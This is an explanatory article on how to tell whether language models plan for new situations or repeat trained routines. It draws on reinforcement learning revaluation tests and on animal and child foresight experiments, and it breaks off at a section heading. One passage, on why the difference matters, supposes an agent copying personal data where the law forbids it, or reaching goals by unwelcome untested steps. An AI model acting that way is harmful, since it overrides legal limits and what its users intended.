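# Testing whether language models plan for new situations or repeat trained routines

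## What planning for a new situation means

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. People now also use them for long computer tasks, during which the models often act in ways that prepare for later steps. Researchers disagree about how to explain this behaviour.

Suppose a model is moving a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. Early on, it exports a table that pairs each old customer number with its new one and saves it in a separate folder, although the current step doesn't require it. Thirty steps later, the old database no longer exists, and the new system rejects a batch of records for a reason specific to this company. The model can fix the problem only because it saved the table.

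One explanation is that the model planned, meaning that it chose its actions by working out what they would lead to. In this case, it would have worked out that the old database would disappear, that something might go wrong after that, and that the table would then be the only link between the two sets of numbers. The other explanation is that the model ran a trained routine, a response fixed by training and triggered by familiar cues, without working out the consequences at the time. Programmers have published many migration scripts, and careful programmers export such a table at the start. A model that learned from those scripts might save the table whenever a job looks like a migration.

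The file is the same under both explanations, and either way the behaviour counts as anticipation, a neutral word for any present state or behaviour adjusted to something that has not happened yet. The explanations predict different behaviour only when circumstances change. If the new system kept the old customer numbers, a model that planned would have no reason to export the table, while a model that ran the routine would export it anyway.

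### How a language model produces text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, and adds it to the end of the text. The model then repeats the computation for each remaining token in the reply.

A system that picks one token at a time may still look further ahead, just as a chess player who makes one move at a time can think several moves ahead. To pick each token, the system runs many layers of calculation, and training favours any calculation that improves the prediction, including one about where the sentence is heading. Experiments are needed to show whether models actually contain such calculations.

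Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In the longest phase, a training program gives the model text, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later phases reward the model for answers that people or automatic checks rate well, and sometimes for finishing whole tasks. After training, the weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model, so it learns nothing lasting from a conversation.

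A model doing a new job therefore draws on its weights and its context window. The weights hold what it learned in training. The context window, the text the model can take in at once, holds the instructions, the documents and everything that has happened in the job so far. In the example, facts about this particular company can only be in the context window, while the model's habit of exporting tables, if it has one, is in the weights.

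An agent can have good practical reasons to save information to a file, whether or not it works them out. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) gives three reasons to doubt that an agent can rely on larger context windows to carry its whole history: reprocessing the entire history at every step is inefficient, an agent that runs for decades would almost certainly outgrow any window, and models have done worse on very long inputs.

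A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps enter the context window, so every later token can depend on them, and the model can use them to work out consequences. For example, it might write that the old database will be shut down soon and that the table should be exported before then. But migration guides contain sentences like these, and a model could reproduce one as part of a familiar pattern. A written plan is therefore some evidence of planning, but weaker evidence than it first appears.

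An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again. The model itself only produces text. Software around it, called the harness, executes certain lines of that text as commands and adds the results to the context window. The harness also gives the model its tools, its memory, a format for acting and, usually, standing instructions. If those instructions tell the model to keep copies of intermediate results, the saved table in the example is evidence that the model follows instructions, but little evidence that it plans.

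### Three forms of anticipation

In *The evolution of foresight*, the psychologists Suddendorf and Corballis (2007) proposed that some memory systems allow more flexible anticipation than others. They used a standard division of human memory into three kinds: procedural memory for how to do things, semantic memory for general knowledge, and episodic memory for particular events that a person lived through. Each supports its own way of looking ahead, and flexibility increases in that order. We call the three levels fixed, flexible and episodic anticipation; Suddendorf and Corballis call them procedural prospection, semantic prospection and mental time travel.

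Fixed anticipation is future-directed behaviour tied to particular cues, as in a reflex, an instinct or a habit. A hibernating animal may hoard food for a winter it has never experienced because natural selection has built in the behaviour, which works as long as winters keep coming. Suddendorf and Corballis treat instinct separately from procedural memory, which an individual acquires by learning, but a learned response can depend just as much on its cue. For example, an animal that has often heard a sound before food arrives will salivate at the sound. Similarly, a language model might begin every data-analysis program by loading the same few software libraries. Those lines prepare for later code, but the model writes them even when the program never uses the libraries.

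Flexible anticipation means using general knowledge about how things work to adjust behaviour when conditions change. In experiments, apes have passed up food in front of them to take a tool that gets them food later. Their anticipation is flexible if they choose the tool for what it can do and would choose a different tool for a different container, but psychologists disagree about whether this explains the apes' choices. An agent would show flexible anticipation if it skipped the export after reading that the new database keeps the old customer numbers, or if it copied the table into its written report after finding that it could not save files.

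Episodic anticipation means imagining a particular future event, with its own circumstances, in order to prepare for it. A person getting ready for a job interview imagines the likely questions and possible replies. The best-known candidate among animals is the scrub-jay, a bird that hides food. DeChant cites one experiment in which the birds behaved as if they remembered what they had hidden, where and when, and another in which they appeared to plan for the future when hiding food. A language model agent might find a notice saying that a contractor will take the database offline on Thursday evening and reset all passwords. It copies the table it needs on Wednesday and asks for new credentials in advance. No general rule about migrations would produce both actions, because they depend on the details in the notice.

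Endel Tulving, the psychologist who first separated episodic from semantic memory, came to define episodic memory by the conscious experience of remembering. Nobody can observe that experience in an animal, so Suddendorf and Corballis looked instead for voluntary behaviour that solves a future problem that is not yet manifest. Before crediting an animal with mental time travel, a researcher must also rule out chance, innate predisposition, and procedural and semantic prospection. By that standard, they found no convincing evidence in any non-human animal as of 2007. The same approach suits language models, so "episodic anticipation" here means constructing a future event and using it to prepare, and leaves open whether any experience goes with it.

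*Past and future, human and nonhuman, semantic/procedural and episodic* (2007), a commentary published alongside the paper, favors a different taxonomy, which stresses how late in evolution notions of time entered memory. The ranking is still a rough guide to where models are likely to be strong or weak. DeChant observes that most machine learning research concerns what a psychologist would call semantic or procedural memory, and that very few models are designed to form memories of events that happen to them after training. A model therefore has ample memory for fixed and flexible anticipation, but for episodic anticipation it depends on what its context window or saved notes contain.

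### Simulation, prediction, intention and planning

The three forms describe how closely anticipation depends on cues and how specific it is, but they don't distinguish the things people do when thinking about the future. Szpunar, Spreng and Schacter proposed four modes of future thinking in *A taxonomy of prospection* (2014) and restated them in a chapter, *Toward a Taxonomy of Future Thinking* (2016). Simulation is constructing a detailed mental representation of the future. Prediction is estimating how likely an outcome is or how one will react to it. Intention is setting a goal, and planning is identifying and ordering steps toward a goal state.

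In the database job, simulation would mean representing a situation where the new system rejects the records after the old one is gone. Prediction would be estimating the probability of that failure. Intention would be setting the goal of being able to repair the records, and planning would be scheduling the export before the shutdown. A model might do some of these and not others. It may accurately forecast that migrations often go wrong and still take no precaution, or it may save the table without having estimated the risk. A forecasting test is therefore at best indirect evidence about planning.

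Their definition of planning is also broader than the one needed here. An agent that recites the usual steps of a database migration in the usual order has arguably identified and organised steps toward a goal, even if it has worked out nothing about the particular database.

Szpunar and colleagues say each mode can fall anywhere on a continuum from episodic to semantic. Imagining next week's meeting is near the episodic end, imagining the state of the environment in twenty years is near the semantic end, and imagining a successful career is somewhere in between. Brain injuries suggest that episodic and semantic thinking about the future are partly separate abilities. One patient with amnesia could not reliably say what he might do in the future but could discuss problems facing the world, such as global warming. Another patient, who had surgery on the left temporal lobe, showed roughly the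 reverse. But damage to regions that support general knowledge can also impair the ability to imagine personal events.

Martin Ordas et al. note in *Role of episodic and semantic memory in episodic foresight* that different researchers have used "episodic future thinking", "episodic foresight", "prospection" and "simulation" for much the same ability to pre-experience one's personal future.

### What makes a situation new

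A situation is novel if a model cannot copy the solution from its training. This is hard to establish for a large model because the training data are enormous and developers seldom publish them in full. The data may include the test or close copies of it, a problem known as contamination. Situations can also differ from training in various ways, so researchers who call a task "new" need to specify how it differs.

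The least demanding change is to the surface details of a task. For example, the database might hold orchids and greenhouse numbers instead of the customers in the training examples, while every step of the solution stays the same. Success shows that the model did not depend on the exact wording, but little more, because a trained routine with even slightly broad cues would also succeed.

A new combination of known parts is a harder test. Suppose the training data contained many exports of tables and many descriptions of computers that wipe their disks at each restart, but no job that involved both. If an agent doing such a job saves the table in the usual folder, the next restart will erase it. An agent that succeeds can't be repeating a stored sequence for the whole job, but it may be following two shorter routines. One is to export the table when the job is a migration, and the other is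 to use remote storage when the disk is temporary, which is common advice. Together, these routines let the agent succeed without working out where the table will be in thirty steps.

Some new situations change the rules of the environment. For example, saving a copy of a record might lock the original for a day. An agent that usually copies records before moving them would then have to move every record first. This kind of novelty best separates planning from repeating a trained routine, because the two lead to opposite actions. However, the model has to be told the new rule or discover it by trial, and models are trained to follow instructions. If the prompt says "save nothing until the end", the model can succeed just by obeying. The prompt therefore has to state the locking rule and leave the model to work out the consequence.

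Suddendorf and Corballis similarly thought that the strongest cases for mental time travel in animals would come from tests that require transfer to new problems and span different domains.

Even a test with new rules doesn't clearly show whether a model is planning, because a trained routine can be very general. The maxim "before you delete something, copy whatever you could not recreate" applies to databases, photographs and manuscripts. An agent that had absorbed it in training would save the right table in many jobs unlike any of its training examples. The agent would have to work out what could not be recreated, but it would already have learned to copy such things before deleting them. Similarly, a child who has learned long multiplication by drill can multiply numbers that nobody has ever multiplied before. Training could even instil a general procedure for comparing actions by their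 outcomes. The agent would then produce a plan each time by following what is, in one sense, a routine.

"Routine" and "plan" are therefore best understood as the ends of a range. At one end, a cue triggers a choice that training fixed in advance, and at the other, the choice depends on consequences the model works out at the time. Learning theory has a sharper version of this contrast, between values cached from past rewards and outcomes computed by simulation. An experiment that alters the consequences can show how closely a model's choices follow them, and for which alterations. This is a weaker result than showing that the model plans, but it is usually the most the evidence can support.

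### Why the difference matters

One practical reason to ask is that developers need to predict how an agent will behave on unfamiliar jobs. A developer might test an agent on a thousand migrations and find that it saves a copy of the right table every time. That result doesn't show whether the agent was planning or following a routine. If it was following a routine, the result is little evidence of how it will handle jobs with different cues. The agent may take no precaution in a job that doesn't look like a migration, and it may copy personal data where the law forbids copies because the usual cue was present. If it was planning, its good performance should carry over better to unfamiliar jobs, but so should its ability to reach a goal by untested steps, some of them unwelcome.

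The other reason concerns what kind of thing a language model is. Flexible pursuit of goals is a common mark of agency, and on some views it is also evidence of consciousness, meaning subjective experience. The most detailed attempt to combine such evidence is the Digital Consciousness Model, a statistical model from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The model, described in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026), starts from 206 indicators, which are properties as close as possible to observation. These indicators bear on 20 broader features, such as intelligence, agency and flexibility. How much each feature counts depends on 13 "stances" on consciousness, some of which are scientific theories and others informal outlooks. The paper defines flexibility as handling new situations in ways that go beyond pre-programmed responses,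 which is close to the question about the saved file.

For each indicator, experts estimated the probability that the leading language models of 2024 had the property. Six experts answered for every indicator and ten more for part of the list. The model averages these probabilities and uses them to update a starting probability of consciousness, which Shiller and colleagues set at one in six for every system. For the 2024 language models, the median result fell to 0.08. The result was just under one half for chickens, 0.85 for humans, and 0.006 for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Shiller and colleagues warn against reading 0.08 as the chance that these language models are conscious, since it depends heavily on the arbitrary starting point. They place more trust in the direction of the change and the ranking of the systems.

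Many of the indicators concern anticipation or planning. The table paraphrases the questions behind nine of them and gives a simpler possible explanation for a "yes" to each.

| Indicator | What the experts judged | A simpler route to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation Gradient | Responses or attention build up as an expected event approaches | Conditioning to a signal |
| Delay Gratification | The system gives up an immediate reward for a larger later one, even against its current preferences | Training that rewarded waiting |
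| Plans for Future Needs | It prepares for needs beyond the current situation, for example by storing food or making tools for later | A hibernator's instinct to hoard |
| Practice Behavior | It rehearses for future scenarios with no immediate benefit | An instinct to play |
| Adoption of Novel Means | It takes up a method it has not used before when a new opportunity makes that method better | A method new to this task but common in training |
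| Puzzle-Solving Tests | It solves puzzles of several steps, such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes crates into place | Memory of published solutions |
| New Game Performance | It learns to play well from the rules of a game it was not specifically trained on | Habits carried over from similar games |
| Simulations of Future | It simulates specific future scenarios and their outcomes | A fluent description of a typical scenario |
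| Plan Consideration Detection | Monitoring of its internal states could reveal that it weighs several alternatives | Internal activity that reflects the options without affecting the choice |

The list also includes Planning Competence, on whether the system can solve problems that require complex multi-step plans, and items on inventing strategies, creating tools and planning actions that alter causes. A few questions are worded to rule out the simpler explanation. Simulations of Future, for instance, requires something beyond simple prediction or pattern recognition. For most of the others, the expert has to judge whether the simpler explanation is enough. The saved customer table would fit Plans for Future Needs well whether a plan or a routine had produced it.

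Shiller and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in general terms. They write that some indicators are not directly observable, and that an expert's answer may reflect a prior view of what it takes to have the property at all. On the planning items, an expert who thinks that language models repeat patterns and an expert who thinks that they reason could look at the same saved file and enter very different probabilities. The survey covered only models from before the spread of reasoning models, which Shiller and colleagues left for later work. According to a note on the paper's first page, *The Economist* has since used the same indicators with updated data in an August 2026 article.

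## How to tell a learned routine from a computed plan

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a learner can improve its choices through rewards, has exact versions of both explanations of the saved table and a third method that falls between them. All three lead to the same choices as long as a task stays as it was in training, but certain changes to the task make their choices differ. Researchers have used those changes to test rats, people and, more recently, language models.

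The theory describes a task as a set of states, such as the rooms of a maze, each with some possible actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s′) is the reward for arriving there. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward a learner can expect after taking action a in state s. The methods differ in what the learner stores during training and how much it computes when choosing an action.

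### Three ways of choosing

The cheapest method is to store one number for each action in each state and pick the action with the highest number. These numbers are cached values. Theorists call the method model-free, because the learner keeps no record of where its actions lead. In the standard version, Q-learning, the learner corrects the number after every step:

> new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + η × [R(s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

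Here max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value stored for any action in the new state. The error, in brackets, is the reward just received plus that value, minus the old value. The learning rate η sets how much of the error the learner corrects. With each trip, a reward at the end of a path raises values one step further back, until it affects the choice at the start.

A cached value is a kind of prediction, since it summarizes the reward that has tended to follow an action. But it combines where the action leads with how good that place is, so the learner can't revise either separately. Of the three methods, using cached values is closest to a trained routine.

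The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, keeps the two facts apart. The learner stores a map of which states tend to follow each action, and a separate list of what each state is worth:

> M(s, a, z) = expected discounted number of later visits to state z after action a in state s
>
> Q(s, a) = the sum, over all states z, of M(s, a, z) × R(z)

To choose, the learner multiplies the stored visits by the current rewards and adds up the results. It learns the map by the same kind of error correction as cached values, with visits in place of rewards. The map contains only totals, not the individual steps that produced them. These totals are also based on the choices the learner made in training, so they may be wrong if it chooses differently later in the path.

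Model-based search stores only single steps. The learner has a transition model, which is its estimate of T, and an estimate of R, and combines them when it has to choose:

> Q(s, a) = the sum, over all next states s′, of T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The right-hand side resembles the error formula for cached values, but the learner computes Q(s′, a′) instead of looking it up. This computation, the formal counterpart of planning, applies the same formula to the next state, then to the one after that, until the paths end.

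Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe the choice of method as a trade-off between flexibility and computation. A learner with a transition model can answer almost any question about the future if it has enough time, but the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. Even an efficient procedure that updates every state in turn needs steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states for each sweep. With 4 actions and 1,000 states, each sweep takes about four million steps. Stored predictions avoid most of this computation, but the learner can use them to answer only the questions it prepared them for.

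### A worked example

Suppose a maze has two doors at the start, L and R. Door L opens into room A, which leads to X, where the reward is 10. Door R opens into room B, which leads to Y, where the reward is 4. Rooms A and B are empty, and we can ignore discounting.

After training, a learner with cached values stores a value of 10 for door L and 4 for door R. A learner with a successor representation expects one visit to X and none to Y after door L, so it calculates a value of 1 × 10 + 0 × 4 = 10. For door R, it calculates 0 × 10 + 1 × 4 = 4. A model-based learner follows the path from L through A to X and finds 10, then follows the path from R through B to Y and finds 4. All three learners therefore choose door L.

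**The reward at X falls to 0.** The experimenter places each learner at X, where it finds nothing, then returns it to the start for a single choice. The learner with cached values hasn't walked through door L again, so its value for L is still 10, and it chooses L. The successor learner changes its reward for X to 0. Its map is unchanged, so door L is now worth 1 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 0, and it chooses R. The model-based learner also changes its reward for X, traces L to an empty X in its model, and chooses R.

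The learner with cached values would eventually correct them by walking the path. With a learning rate of one half, the first walk lowers only the number for room A. The next three lower the number for door L from 10 to 7.5, then 5, then about 3.1. That number doesn't fall below 4 until the fourth walk, so the learner makes four useless trips before it tries the other door.

**The paths swap.** X is worth 10 again and Y is still worth 4, but room A now leads to Y and room B leads to X. Each learner discovers this by starting in the rooms, without passing through either door. The cached-value learner updates its values for the rooms but not for the doors, so it still chooses L. The successor learner corrects its map for the two rooms, but its entry for door L still predicts a visit to X, so it values L at 10 and also chooses wrongly. The model-based learner works out that L leads through A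 to Y, worth 4, and that R leads through B to X, worth 10, so it chooses R.

**An option that the learner used to avoid becomes valuable.** In this version of the original maze, room B has always had a second exit, leading to Z, where the reward was 1. In training the learner always preferred Y. Then the reward at Z rises to 20, and the learner discovers this at Z. Only a reward has changed, yet the successor learner still chooses L, because its map for door R predicts a visit to Y and none to Z. The model-based learner computes that it can reach Z through room B's second exit, so it chooses R.

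The table gives each learner's choice, with its computed values for L and R in brackets.

| Change after training | Cached values | Successor representation | Model-based search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | L (10, 4) | L (10, 4) | L (10, 4) |
| X falls to 0 | L (10, 4) | R (0, 4) | R (0, 4) |
| Paths swap | L (10, 4) | L (10, 4) | R (4, 10) |
| Z rises to 20 | L (10, 4) | L (10, 4) | R (10, 20) |

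A revaluation test changes a reward or a connection after learning and then checks whether choices change at once. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, stress that model-based learners and learners with cached values differ in kind here, not in learning speed. A model-based learner can make the right choice on its first attempt, while a learner with cached values must usually first travel from the start to the place that changed. Experimenters therefore look at the first choice after the change, or give no reward during the test, so that the test itself can't retrain the learner.

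### Devaluation in rats

The logic predates the formulas, and Russek and colleagues trace it to the psychologist Edward Tolman's maze experiments with rodents. In some, the animal explores a maze before it learns where the food is. In others, a barrier blocks the path it has learned. Both kinds test whether the animal immediately takes the best available path.

The most widely adopted version replaces the maze with a lever. In two experiments reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them a second type whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the other group an aversion to the free food, by injecting the rats with lithium chloride after they ate it, which made them ill. Finally, both groups could press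 the lever, but pressing no longer produced food.

Rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the control group did. The lever produced no food during the test, so they can't have learned from pressing it that its result was now unpleasant. General sickness or loss of appetite doesn't explain the difference either, because the control rats had also been ill and had acquired an aversion to a different food. Later tests confirmed that this aversion was about as strong. The rats must therefore have stored something about which food the lever produced. This corresponds to X falling to 0 in the maze, so the result counts against cached values alone but doesn't separate a successor representation from model-based search.

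Satiety can lower the value of a food, as illness can. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* let mice drink their fill of one flavour for 45 minutes before the test. On one day this was the flavour they had earned by pressing, and on another it was a flavour they had received elsewhere, so each mouse served as its own control. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the earned flavour.

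A rat that keeps pressing is harder to interpret than the table suggests, because it may not yet know that the food has become unpleasant. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a dispute about this. In earlier experiments, Balleine and Dickinson paired sugar water with illness once and found that rats pressed less only if they tasted the sugar water again before the test. The psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats pressed less even without the second taste.

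Balleine and colleagues suspected that the answer depends on how close an action is to the reward. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse for half of them. After one session rewarded with sugar water, eight rats received the injection at once and eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats injected at once performed the second action less often than the other rats did, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, the researchers made all the rats ill immediately and let half of them taste the sugar water again. The extra taste reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

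Balleine and colleagues concluded that two processes control a rat's actions. Actions close to a reward respond to signals associated with it, while earlier actions depend on the value the animal has experienced for itself. A rat can therefore pass a devaluation test on one action and fail it on another within the same short sequence, so a single verdict on the animal would be misleading.

Long training doesn't always turn a deliberate action into a habit, although many researchers expected it to. *Investigating habits* recounts Adams's early work, in which animals that had not trained far beyond learning the task pressed less after devaluation. But when Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) gave rats extended training in which rewards depended on the number of presses, the rats stayed sensitive to devaluation, and their sensitivity even appeared to grow (*Maintained goal-directed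 control with overtraining on ratio schedules*). In separate experiments, Garr, Bushra and colleagues rewarded presses according to the time that had passed, and varied how closely the rate of pressing matched the rate of reward. The rats adjusted to devaluation even when the match was weak, contrary to a long-standing theory that animals need a strong match to act with the outcome in view. The amount of practice is therefore a poor guide to whether a learner is following a routine. Similarly, a task being common in a language model's training data doesn't show that the model is following a routine when it does the task.

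### Changing rewards and changing paths in people

Devaluation changes only the reward. To test for a successor representation, an experiment also has to change which states follow which. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of change in the same task.

Participants first learned two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. In the next phase, the sequences began at the second picture, so participants did not see the first pictures. In reward revaluation, the two rewards changed places. In transition revaluation, the third pictures changed places, and each kept its own reward. In both cases, the sequence that used to end in the better reward now ended in the worse one. Participants then said which of the two first pictures they preferred to start from.

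Momennejad and colleagues found that people revised their preferences more readily when the rewards had changed than when the order of pictures had changed. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* explains that researchers had usually taken success on either kind of change as a sign of model-based learning, because people never re-experienced the starting points. On that view, the two changes should be about equally hard to adjust to. A learner with cached values would fail on both and a fully model-based learner would succeed on both, so the gap suggests that people rely partly on stored predictions of what follows what. A pure successor learner would never adjust to the new order, but people did, so a mixture of stored predictions and model-based computation fits the results better.

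The gap may also arise because people compute their choices from a transition model but are slow to change it. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* later gave 130 low-risk drinkers a multi-stage decision task and compared their choices with simulations of several methods. One simulated learner was model-based, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and only 0.3 for transitions.

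Those rates produce the same gap in the maze above. One visit to an empty X lowers the learner's estimate of its reward from 10 to 1, and the learner switches to R at once. But after one visit to each room with the paths swapped, it still gives the old connections a probability of 0.7. Door L is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 and door R is worth 5.8, so it stays with L. After a second visit to each room, the values are about 6.9 and 7.1, and it switches. If tested after only one visit to each room, this learner would look just like one with a successor representation, even though it computed every choice from a transition model. Experimenters can guard against this by checking separately that people have learned the new connections.

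### What a correct choice leaves open

These three methods don't correspond one to one with the three forms of anticipation described earlier. Cached values resemble fixed anticipation, although an instinct needs no learned values. The successor representation and model-based search can both produce flexible anticipation, but for different ranges of changes. Neither is specifically episodic. A model-based learner can search using general knowledge of how databases work, or using one notice that a contractor will arrive on Thursday evening. A model-free learner can also use memories of particular events, by replaying them to update its cached values.

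Replay also makes a correct first choice weaker evidence that the learner planned at the moment of choosing. Russek and colleagues describe an approach called Dyna, in which a learner practises between real experiences. It draws single steps from memory or from a transition model and applies the cached-value formula to each. In the maze, a learner that has just found X empty could take four imaginary walks through door L, using its new estimate of the reward. These would lower L's cached value to 3.1, exactly as four real walks would. Back at the start, the learner would immediately choose R by looking up cached values, having worked out the consequences before it reached the choice. Russek and colleagues note that with enough such practice, cached values can come close to those that a model-based method computes. They propose a similar remedy for the successor representation, in which replay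 updates the stored map.

One system can also use several methods at once. Neuroscientists have suggested that the brain runs model-based and model-free systems in parallel, and successful game-playing programs search a few moves ahead and then use learned values to judge the positions they reach. A mixture can produce a pattern that matches none of the columns in the table. Suppose a learner in the maze looks one step ahead, to the rooms, and then uses cached values. When X becomes empty, it fails because its cached value for room A is still 10. When the paths swap, it succeeds because it has already learned from visiting the rooms that A is now worth 4 and B is worth 10. This pattern is the reverse of a successor learner's, and it depends on where in the maze the learner discovered the change.

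A large neural network raises a further problem because it may have learned a general procedure for revaluation tasks. A language model usually receives both the maze and the change in its prompt, and its weights stay fixed, so a correct answer can't come from updating a cached value for that maze. But the model could have learned such a procedure from the many puzzles in its training data in which a prize moves or a road closes. That procedure might be to follow each path, add up the rewards and compare the totals, which would still count as planning.

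The procedure might also be a shortcut, such as "when the favourite gets worse, choose the other one". That rule gives the right answer when X falls to 0, even if the model never works out where the doors lead. To detect the shortcut, a test must include changes for which the rule fails. If X falls from 10 to 6, the better choice is still L. If the paths and the rewards both swap, door L leads to Y, which is now worth 10, so L is again correct. A model that switches to R in these cases is reacting to the announcement of a change. A model that answers correctly across many such variations is more likely to be computing outcomes, though an elaborate enough set of shortcuts could still produce the same answers.

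Different processes can lead to the same choice. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) gives the example of a left turn at a junction, which might follow a comparison of two routes, a cached response to a familiar sight or some local rule, and concludes that a correct choice does not by itself establish the process that produced it. A choice can still rule out particular processes. For example, a correct first choice after the paths swap rules out a learner that relies on old cached values and has had no chance to practise. Measurements inside a network can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour.

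Research on pigeons shows how a second experiment can overturn a plausible interpretation of the first. *Coding of stimuli by animals* (Zentall, 2010) reviews work from 1981 in which Honig and Wasserman showed pigeons a red or green light and, after a delay, a pattern of lines. For one group, red meant that pecking at any lines would bring food, and green meant that it would not. For another group, the right response depended on both the colour of the light and the direction of the lines. As the delay grew longer, the first group's performance declined much less than the second's. Honig and Wasserman concluded that the first group were remembering what they intended to do, since "peck" or "don't peck" is easier to remember than a rule about colours and lines.

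Urcuioli and Zentall noticed that the first group could also be expecting food after red and no food after green. In 1992 they trained some pigeons to earn food by pecking after one colour and by not pecking after the other. These birds could still form an intention to peck or not, but they could not use the expected reward to tell the colours apart. Their performance fell quickly with longer delays, so remembered intentions could not explain the original result. The first group did seem to remember something about the future, but it was more likely whether food was coming than whether to peck.

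## How foresight is tested in animals and children

Animals can't say what they expect to need tomorrow, and a three-year-old's answer may be weak evidence of foresight. Psychologists therefore look for situations in which preparing for the future leads to a different choice than simpler processes would. Most of their experiments are object-choice tasks, in which the subject picks one of several objects and can use it only later, often in another place. Researchers have reported success in apes, ravens, crows and children. Critics have usually found a simpler explanation that the design did not rule out, and later researchers have tried to rule it out.

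### The spoon test

The best-known object-choice task comes from an Estonian children's story. As Corda and Zapata retell it in *El futuro como tarea* (2026), a philosophical review of this research, a girl dreams that she is at a party and can't eat the cake because she has no spoon. The next night she goes to bed with a spoon in her hand. In 2005 Endel Tulving turned the story into a test. The subject meets a problem that it can't solve without a tool. Later, in a different place, it can pick up the tool and keep it. Tulving reviewed the animal evidence then available and concluded that animals lack mental time travel.

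A subject can pass the spoon test without thinking about eating cake later. If it has often eaten with spoons, it may simply like them and would choose one over a pebble whether or not it expects to need one.

Suddendorf and Corballis, whose levels of anticipation range from fixed to episodic, drew up stricter requirements. Corda and Zapata list four, each of which removes a simpler explanation:

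- The subject gets a single trial, so it can't learn the right choice by trial and error during the test.
- The problem is new. Neither the subject's own history of rewards nor an instinct of its species should already favour the right object.
- The choice takes place at a different time and in a different place from the problem, so that nothing in view can trigger it.
- The subject succeeds in more than one domain, such as food and tools, which a single specialised predisposition could not explain.

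Suddendorf and Busby designed a two-room task to meet these demands without using language. During training, the subject spends time in room A, where it can drink all it wants, and then moves to room B, where it gets salty food and nothing to drink. Before each move, it may choose a toy to take along. The experimenters vary the rooms so that no single feature becomes a cue. In the test, they add a drink to the choices for the first time. A subject that takes the drink more often than chance seems to expect that it will be thirsty.

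The subject learns from repeated visits what room B is like, but it can't learn to take a drink there, because it has never had that option. This rules out trial and error and past rewards as explanations. The salty food is out of sight when the subject chooses, and the subject isn't thirsty, so neither the place nor a present need should prompt the choice. Suddendorf and Busby also proposed adding other new objects, in case subjects choose the drink because it is new, and a control group that can drink freely in room B. If subjects simply like drinks, the control group should take them just as often. The fourth requirement calls for a second version of the task in another domain, since this one tests only thirst.

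The subject might still be acting on a present need. After several rounds, signs of an upcoming move to room B might make it slightly thirsty, just as a sound that precedes food makes an animal salivate.

Suddendorf and colleagues concluded from their experiments that children have this kind of foresight from about age four. A later experiment, described below, suggests the age is five.

### Acting for a need the animal doesn't feel

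The two-room task offers the drink when the subject isn't thirsty because of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which holds that animals can't anticipate needs or desires they don't currently have. Corda and Zapata trace the hypothesis to a 1985 text by the psychologist Doris Bischof-Köhler. Under the hypothesis, a hungry animal may work hard for food it will eat much later, but a full one should do nothing about tomorrow's hunger unless instinct drives it.

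Food storing is an obvious way to test foresight in birds. In 2007 Raby and colleagues taught scrub-jays that they would get no breakfast in certain places. When the birds could store food, they favoured the places where they expected no breakfast the next morning. They also took account of which type of food a place would lack. Canada jays, which belong to the same family, do not seem to do this, according to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review.

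The breakfast result has two simpler explanations. Jays depend on stored food, and natural selection may have given them flexible rules for storing it that they can't apply to anything else. They may also follow a rule such as "put food where you have gone hungry", which requires only experience of past mornings and no thought of the next one. Either process would lead the birds to store food in the same places as planning would.

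The breakfast experiment also doesn't fully separate present from future desires, because a bird that is a little hungry in the evening wants food now as well as tomorrow. Researchers can separate the two by using specific satiety, an animal's reduced liking for a food it has just eaten relative to one it hasn't. Suppose a jay has filled up on peanuts, so it now prefers raisins, and it can store either food. It has learned from earlier rounds that it will get a large meal of raisins just before it recovers its stores, and by then it will prefer peanuts. The jay will store raisins if it acts on its present desire, but peanuts if it acts for its later one.

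Scrub-jays and Eurasian jays both appear to store the food they will want later rather than the food they want now. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a 2024 review, calls this clear evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. It adds that squirrel monkeys have passed a test of the hypothesis, while rats and rhesus macaques appear to have failed. It also notes that critics dispute whether any of these animals showed human-like foresight, and that some of the findings have failed to replicate.

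The evidence against the hypothesis is stronger than the evidence for planning. A jay could choose to store peanuts without imagining being full of raisins. On earlier rounds, it may have found its stored raisins unappealing when it dug them up, and its peanuts welcome. If a jay can link storing food with what it finds much later, it could have learned from those rounds to store peanuts. That choice would still go against its present desire, so it would still count against the hypothesis.

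### Apes that save tools

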